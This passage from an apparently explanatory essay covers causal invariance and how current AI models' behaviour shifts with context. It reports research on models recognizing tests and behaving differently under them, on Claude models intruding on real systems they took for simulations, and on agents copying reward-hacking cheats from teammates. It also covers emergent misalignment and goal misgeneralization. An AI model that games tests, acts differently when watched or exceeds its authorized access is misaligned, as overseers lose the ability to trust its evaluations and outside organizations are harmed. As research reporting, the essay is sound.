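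Srivastava and colleagues also used a test that rewords the text or adds irrelevant material without changing which response is better. Crome, which had not trained on these changes, did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23. This is some of the best evidence that training on one set of variations can help with others. But Crome's accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the original test, a drop only slightly smaller than RRM's 21.5%.

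Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that the misleading features are not effects of the causal ones, so it also doesn't cover important cases where an answer becomes longer because it becomes more complete.

Other researchers try to separate the two kinds of feature inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that this made scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) estimates hidden variables that are free of bias, then trains the reward model only on those.

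### Reasoning across subjects

The subject of a problem can also serve as the environment. A model that can solve a problem about prices may fail when the same arithmetic appears in a problem about drug doses. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of each problem and write versions of it in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on these versions.

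At each training step, the method calculates how each version would change each of the model's parameters. It then multiplies the average change to each parameter by $e^{-\tau V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the changes across versions. At the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.5$, a parameter with zero variance gets the full average change, while one with a variance of 4 gets only 14% of it. High variance is meant to indicate a shortcut that works in only one subject, but it could also reflect real knowledge that only one subject needs.

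On one reasoning benchmark, LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, reached 79.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% with the best competing method. When an open-weight model wrote the problems instead of GPT-4.5, accuracy was about two points lower. The open-weight model also preserved the logical structure less well.

*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to correcting facts in models that handle both images and text, using different prompts as the environments.

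### Testing answers for invariance

Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance when a model answers a question, which requires no special training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Receive a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
3. Have the model answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning if available.
4. Ask the model what all the answers have in common, and use that as the final answer.
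5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the final answer.

For example, the question might describe a patient's symptoms, and the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

The existing technique self-consistency also samples many answers, but it uses the same prompt each time and takes a majority vote, so it can't detect an error that the prompt causes consistently. Varying the perspective might reveal such an error, and the model can also compare the reasoning behind conflicting answers. Lopez-Paz thinks this could make invariance easier to find in language models than in classifiers, which output labels with little information about how they were reached. Comparing the reasoning works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached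 its answer.

The main weakness is that one model produces all the perspectives. If its training data repeated a false medical claim, all three "specialists" might repeat it. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the procedure can't reveal errors shared by the whole training corpus, and suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to find them.

Keeping only what the answers share can also discard the correct diagnosis, for example when the patient has a rare blood disease that only the hematologist's answer mentions. With too many perspectives, what the answers share may be too vague to be useful. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, so nobody yet knows how often these problems would occur.

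### Who chooses the variations

These methods do not specify which variations a model should ignore. Lopez-Paz notes that developers mostly make this choice today, through the data they select, modify or generate. In the experiments above, language models often wrote the variations, so the results also depend on which variations those models could produce and how well the variations preserved the original request.

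As with any training environments, the variations must also change how useful each shortcut is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies invariant risk minimization to text classification, does this deliberately, but in ordinary use a developer may not know which shortcuts to vary. For example, if every version of a safety request were in English, an invariance penalty would provide no direct evidence about how the model responds to the same request in Korean.

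The new prompts used for testing usually closely resembled the training variations. Wang and colleagues used new wordings and procedures for the same three kinds of task. Demir and colleagues trained on explicit mentions of race and gender, and their word swaps left names unchanged, although a name can suggest both. None of the experiments deliberately varied how much a prompt looked like a test, though some current models respond to signs of being tested.

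## What could stay fixed in the behavior of a general-purpose AI system

In the language-model experiments, researchers chose which changes of context a model should ignore and trained it to ignore them. Something in or around a general-purpose system might also stay fixed without such training, and people could then use it to predict how the system will behave in new situations. The candidates, each of which would guarantee something different, are the network itself, people's judgment of the right response, the system's model of the world, its goal, and the preferences behind its decisions.

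### The network's weights

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Until the next update, the model is the same function everywhere, so a given prompt leads to the same distribution of responses in a test as in use. This invariance holds by construction, and it makes a test of a prompt informative about how the model will respond to the same prompt in use.

Keeping a network's function fixed doesn't make its responses to other prompts good. On Colored MNIST, the network from ordinary training computed the same function throughout, yet it did well on the training data and worse than chance on the test data. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error. Allowing leading zeros, there are 64 pairs of three-digit numbers and 256 pairs of four-digit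 numbers. The training objective doesn't constrain the network's answers to the 192 pairs that include a number too long for three digits. The network may have memorized a table, or it may carry digits correctly for short numbers and do something else for longer ones.

An AI agent that works for hours also routinely gets new inputs, because its input includes the record of what it has done so far.

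### Human judgment of the right response

In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper on invariant risk minimization, a student argues that pictures cause their labels, because a person looks at a picture and then produces the label. Several people often label the same picture, which makes the label depend almost entirely on what the picture shows. If people everywhere label in the same way, $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given a picture, is the same in every environment.

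One could extend this argument from pictures to AI assistants, though Arjovsky and colleagues do not. People's judgment of the right response may be stable *given the full situation*. If so, a system that had learned the rule behind those judgments could apply it correctly in every environment. But the existence of such a rule does not ensure that training has taught it to the system.

The condition about the full situation is also hard to meet. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get into a laptop without the password, and that people who knew the facts would everywhere approve of helping the owner and object to helping a thief. The assistant sees only the request. If 98% of the people who send it in training are owners, helping is right 98% of the time, but that falls to 40% on a website where only 40% are owners, although nobody's judgment has changed. This is the earlier problem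 of an unmeasured cause whose distribution shifts. A longer prompt may not solve it, since a thief can claim to be the owner.

The students' dialogue includes two cases in which the argument fails. In one, a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray, and the argument fails because the X-ray doesn't cause the result. The other is self-supervised learning, where a model predicts one part of its input from another, as in the first and longest stage of training a language model. The next word in a document is not a person's judgment of the words before it, so the argument applies at most to later stages, in which people rate or write responses.

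### The system's model of the world

A system that makes good decisions under many different conditions might do so because it has learned how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a version of this claim. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the expected utility of the best policy $\pi^*$ and that of the system's policy $\pi$:

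$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The shifts considered are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables. For example, an intervention might fix the variable, reverse it or add a constant to it. A *mixture* applies one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

Suppose the system's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions. By the theorem, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, the system's choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. If $\delta = 0$, the model is exact. For small $\delta$, the error in its probabilities is at most proportional to $\delta$, and the model may omit some weak causal links.

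The proof recovers the model from the points at which the system changes its decision. Suppose a system guesses whether a patient has an infection, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It has no information about the patient, but the experimenter tells it which intervention has taken place. The experimenter wants to use only these guesses to find the infection rate $p$ that the system associates with vaccination.

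1. If everyone is vaccinated and $p$ is below one half, the best guess is "no infection". Its advantage over the other guess is $1 - 2p$.
2. If everyone is vaccinated and then deliberately infected, the best guess is "infection", with an advantage of 1.
3. Now the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1 - q$. The advantage of "no infection" is

$$q(1 - 2p) - (1 - q)$$

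This expression increases linearly with $q$, so the best guess switches at only one point, $q = 1/(2 - 2p)$. If the system switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.2$. Repeating the procedure with nobody vaccinated might give an infection rate of 0.7. Since the two rates differ, vaccination affects infection. If the rate without any intervention is 0.4, then 60% of people are vaccinated. The experimenter has recovered the whole causal model without looking inside the system. The general proof does this for every variable, working backward from the utility along each chain of causes.

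The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits classification but excludes most control problems, in which actions change the world. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to them.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise a system could succeed without any knowledge of it.
- The environment variables include all common causes, and each has finitely many possible values.
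- Whoever reconstructs the model already has the utility function.
- Regret is low under interventions on *all* the environment variables, including those that the system can't observe.

In the theorem, the system also receives a description of each shift. This makes the result stronger, because a system that handles the shifts without the description could ignore it.

The last assumption in the list is very demanding for a general-purpose system, and nobody could check it by testing every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect a system robust to fewer shifts to have a less complete model. They also cite some direct evidence that networks learn such models. Researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the board internally. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions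 outside the training distribution.

A system with an accurate causal model would know enough to act competently after a shift, but its goal would still be unknown. The experimenter needed to know the utility function to calculate $p$ from the switching point. A system with the opposite goal, a utility of 1 for each *wrong* guess, would switch at the same value of $q$, with its guesses reversed. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for *any* utility that depends on the modeled variables, so a system could use the same knowledge to pursue a harmful goal as well as a good one.

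### The goal

If a system kept the intended goal in every environment, its mistakes would come only from a lack of ability or information. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system can keep its abilities in new conditions without keeping the intended goal.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

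In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin anyway. The agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Most of the trained agent's successes were therefore probably accidental. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.6 points may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Because the gap is small, the share of coins collected is a poor measure of the agent's goal on its own.

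Langosco and colleagues tested more directly what the agent was pursuing. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent had two learned parts, an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. In 950 test images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. These estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on past it, so no single goal described both parts of even this small agent.

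In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Seeking the color and seeking the shape would both have earned the reward in training, so the reward did not determine which goal was right.

In the terms used for the cows and camels, the coin's position was an unstable feature that never varied in training. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, and Langosco and colleagues think invariance methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But an invariance penalty could not have distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end in the original levels, where the two always happened together.

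Even without such a penalty, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary. The developer of a general-purpose system may not know which alternative goals fit the training data.

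Armstrong and colleagues later tried to supply the missing information, using a method from their own company. The method compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end. After a person picked the coin, further training on the new levels raised the success rate to 71.7%. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, reached 65.4%.

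A small game-playing network is weak evidence about how often large language models acquire the wrong goal. But the experiment does establish that a network can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and it performs well in training. It also suggests that finding a stable goal isn't reassuring by itself, since "move right" carried over to the new levels very well.

### Preferences beneath changing decisions

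People with stable preferences often change their decisions when the consequences change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas used this fact to criticize the forecasting models of the time, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Forecasters estimated from past data how households and firms responded to income, prices and taxes, then used the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people had developed these responses under the old policies and would change them under new ones.

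Suppose a household prefers to keep its spending steady over the next 20 years. If its income rises permanently by \$1,000 a year, it spends \$1,000 more each year. If it receives a single tax rebate of \$1,000, it spends only about \$50 more each year, ignoring interest. A forecaster who had seen only permanent raises would overestimate the rebate's first-year effect by a factor of 20. The household's preference is the same in both cases, so in Haavelmo's terms it is more autonomous than the spending rule. Many economists after Lucas tried to estimate preferences instead of rules.

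*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has only a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the other side. Going right gives it a 70% chance of cheese, and going left gives it a 30% chance. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

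This conflicts with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, because changing how the cheese is placed also changes how the mouse chooses. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw arrows between mechanisms and keep only a weaker assumption that limits which mechanisms can respond in this way to an agent's objectives. Richens and Everitt describe the usual principle as equivalent to assuming that the data-generating process contains no agents.

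The mouse also shows how an invariance test could mislead, although Kenton and colleagues don't discuss such tests. Suppose a researcher watches it in three mazes, with the cheese on the right 70%, 80% and 95% of the time. Once it has learned the odds, a mouse that maximizes its chance of cheese goes right every time in all three, so its choice would look invariant. In a fourth maze, with the cheese on the right 40% of the time, the same mouse would learn to go left every time. The first three mazes couldn't reveal this change because the cheese was on the right more than half the time in each of them.

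A system can adapt to a change only if information about the change reaches it in time. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, a policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent on this definition, but the training process that produced it is. The CoinRun policy is an example of one that didn't adapt, since it kept running right wherever the coin was.

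Language models seem to fall between these cases, though this is an inference from the definition, not a result in the paper. Even if a model's weights are frozen, its prompt can contain new information about the consequences of its actions. If the prompt mentions that the "archive" command now deletes files permanently, a capable model may stop using that command. The function from the *whole* prompt to the response is still the same, but the rule that connects the user's request to the action has changed, so it would be a mistake to treat that rule as a fixed mechanism. A test can differ from real use in this way, because actions in a test often have no real consequences and the prompt may reveal that.

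### How far past behavior limits future behavior

If preferences and beliefs are more stable than decisions, an observer could try to infer them from past behavior and use them to predict new decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out the limits of this approach. They assume that the system always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer can see the system's decisions, their outcomes and the utility it receives, but not its model.

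In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, $Z$, which is 0 or 1, and on hidden factors. In training, 40% of patients have $Z = 1$. The AI is then used on patients who also take a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that predict exactly the same results in training:

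| Patients | The AI's causal model | Recovery, treatment 0 | Recovery, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Either | 40% | 60% |
| All with $Z = 1$ | First | 20% | 80% |
| All with $Z = 1$ | Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with the second would choose treatment 0. The models differ on how the 60% of patients who had $Z = 0$ in training would respond at $Z = 1$, which the training data don't show.

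Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, write $P_d$ for the distribution of results under treatment $d$. The observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 if and only if

$$P_1(Z{=}1,\,Y{=}1) - P_0(Z{=}1,\,Y{=}1) \;>\; 1 - P(Z{=}1)$$

where $Y = 1$ means recovery. The left side is treatment 1's advantage among patients who already had $Z = 1$, and the right side is the share of patients who did not. Here the values are 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If 90% of the training patients had had $Z = 1$, with the same recovery rates among them, the values would have been 0.45 and 0.1. The observer could then have predicted the choice with certainty. Past behavior is therefore a good guide when the new conditions were already common in training, provided the assumptions hold.

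Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible models further. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that decisions under *every* local intervention determine the causal model. At the other extreme, the system learns that the mechanisms of certain variables have changed, but neither it nor the observer has any information about how. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the system did before. Many new situations for a general-purpose system probably lie between these extremes, because developers have some idea of what will change but can't list all of it.

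So far the observer has known the system's utility. If the system has learned a different goal, as in CoinRun, and nothing connects that goal with the intended one, the observer again cannot use past behavior to rule out any decision in the new environment. A partial connection helps a little. The *preference gap* is the difference in expected utility between treatment 1 and treatment 0 for the new patients, according to the AI's own model. It can range from $-1$ to 1, and the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the gap's guaranteed minimum is above zero. With a known goal, the observer can infer from the training data that the gap is at least $-0.4$. If the observer knows only that the AI's own measure of success agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries, the guaranteed minimum falls to $-0.64$.

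These limits apply to evidence from behavior alone. Bellot and colleagues think their results support work on designing AI systems with known world models, or on inferring the models that existing systems have learned.

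## How much the behavior of current models changes with context

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by running safety tests, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Many language models can now tell testing from ordinary use. Whether they act differently as a result varies a lot between models.

### Recognizing a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real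 use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Some of this ability may only be sensitivity to style. In a side experiment, every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

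Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how often models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Written reasoning gives a lower bound, and they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Reasoning can leave out what a model has recognized, so other researchers look at internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

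Anthropic used a similar approach in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the published results show little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

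### Does recognition change behavior?

To measure how context affects behavior, a researcher has to change the model's view of the setting while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line to a task that models often cheat on, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

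Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved success rates in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong objective in their reasoning. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test.

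Researchers can also weaken the internal representations associated with test awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to a summary of that work, *Evaluation Awareness*, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models did normally. Anthropic's June safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 described much higher awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects".

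A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of its ability to find obscure facts online and decrypted the answers.

### When the input reveals the environment

Signs that a language model is being tested could undermine an invariance condition, much as a logo identifying each picture's country would have done for the cow classifier.

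Let $s(x) = 1$ if a prompt $x$ looks like a test and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a policy $\pi$ follows a good rule, $\pi_{\text{good}}$, when $s(x) = 1$ and some other rule when $s(x) = 0$. If every training prompt looks like a test, then in every training environment $e$

$$R_e(\pi) = R_e(\pi_{\text{good}})$$

The two policies give identical responses throughout training, so if one satisfies an invariance condition in training, the other does too. Adding more training environments that look like tests does not distinguish them.

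*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to output a marker when it classifies a prompt as a test. Adding a line that denied the scenario was an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. A line about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

The argument resembles the nonlinear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which a predictor ignores unstable features near the training data and uses them elsewhere. But their predictor has a tiny penalty rather than zero, and it detects new environments by their distance from the training data, which requires many unstable dimensions. A language model may need only a phrase in the prompt to detect a new environment. Their theorem specifies what the predictor does elsewhere and shows that it can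 fail badly. In the argument here, the rule used outside training could be worse than $\pi_{\text{good}}$, equally good or better, and the argument doesn't show that training would produce a policy that switches.

The analogy also weakens when tests and real use overlap. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model classifies 90% of tests and 20% of real requests as tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85. If it misbehaves half the time when it classifies a request as real, it misbehaves in 5% of tests and 40% of real requests. The developer would underestimate the problem by a factor of eight, but 1,000 tests would still reveal about 50 failures, and more if the tests were more realistic.

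### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

A model can also be wrong about its setting. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which usually described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning for only 1% of actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but the context of the task changed its interpretation.

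Anthropic then reran parts of the incidents with small changes. These are the shares of reruns in which the models continued to act against their targets:

| Model | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
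| Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the target was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct prohibition from the operator | 69% | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from 11% to 88%, with no clear change in the model's actions. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 already described the target as real, and the important factor for that model was whether it had permission.

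Relying on a rule such as "the model won't attack systems it believes are real" is therefore risky, because the belief may be biased toward finishing the task and the model may not act on the doubts it expresses. Even a clear instruction quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the researchers reminded it of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

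Tests before release had given no warning of this. In the safety report published with Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and only after describing their surroundings as simulated. Because that description was correct, these rates are uncertain evidence about what the newer models would do to real systems. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

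### Cheating that spreads between agents

The behavior of other agents is another part of the context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test even though the instructions forbade doing so.

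When working alone, 7% of agents using the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect. Teammates worked on the same problem, so agents who saw a cheat were probably more likely to have a problem that invited cheating. Other experiments avoided this difficulty because Vaid chose what the record contained:

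| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A single accepted cheat still had a large additional effect on all three models.

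Agents copied a cheat less often when they saw that it had been rejected, but many still cheated. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who were then shown these cheats also cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected behavior on a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

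Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

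The models' weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout these experiments. Testing an agent alone would measure its response to the rule in one context, and adding a teammate's code to the prompt could change that response completely.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behavior far from the training task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on insecure code could make a language model's behavior worse on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. If writing code and giving advice were independent causal mechanisms in the model, this training should have affected only the code it writes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it.

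*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation. Before the narrow training, the model already had a small set of directions in its internal activations that represented a persona. Narrow training in any of four unrelated subjects used these directions. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the narrow training produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

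If this explanation is right, the results are evidence against treating each task as a separate mechanism, but not against the principle of independent mechanisms. Training may have changed one mechanism, the persona, that influences many kinds of response. To predict what will stay fixed, a developer would then need to know which mechanisms different tasks share.

The change isn't uniform, either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. This suggests some side effects are predictable, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers,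 and that these rates don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Anthropic's study of the incidents tested a larger model, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained in environments that encouraged cheating on tasks. In a simplified simulation of a real attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The eight ordinary Claude models never did.

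### Behavior that stayed stable

Some behavior changes much less with context. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, which rules out a cheating rate above about 3.5% under those conditions at the 95% level. But the same model cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's broader set of tasks designed to expose cheating, so its resistance to social influence on one kind of problem did not mean it was honest on every kind.

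Claude Mythos 5.1's behavior differed in a similar way between two tests. In one, Anthropic gave models programming and data tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of a simulated environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But in the cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in a third of runs.

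OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several settings. In a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Astra never went beyond the authorized target, while Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol did. The improvement therefore extended to more realistic work but was smaller there, perhaps partly because the two measures cover different behavior.

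Astra was also more robust to attackers that differed considerably from the ones OpenAI used in training. Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because OpenAI trained and tested that resistance with the same general method. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognize the tests.
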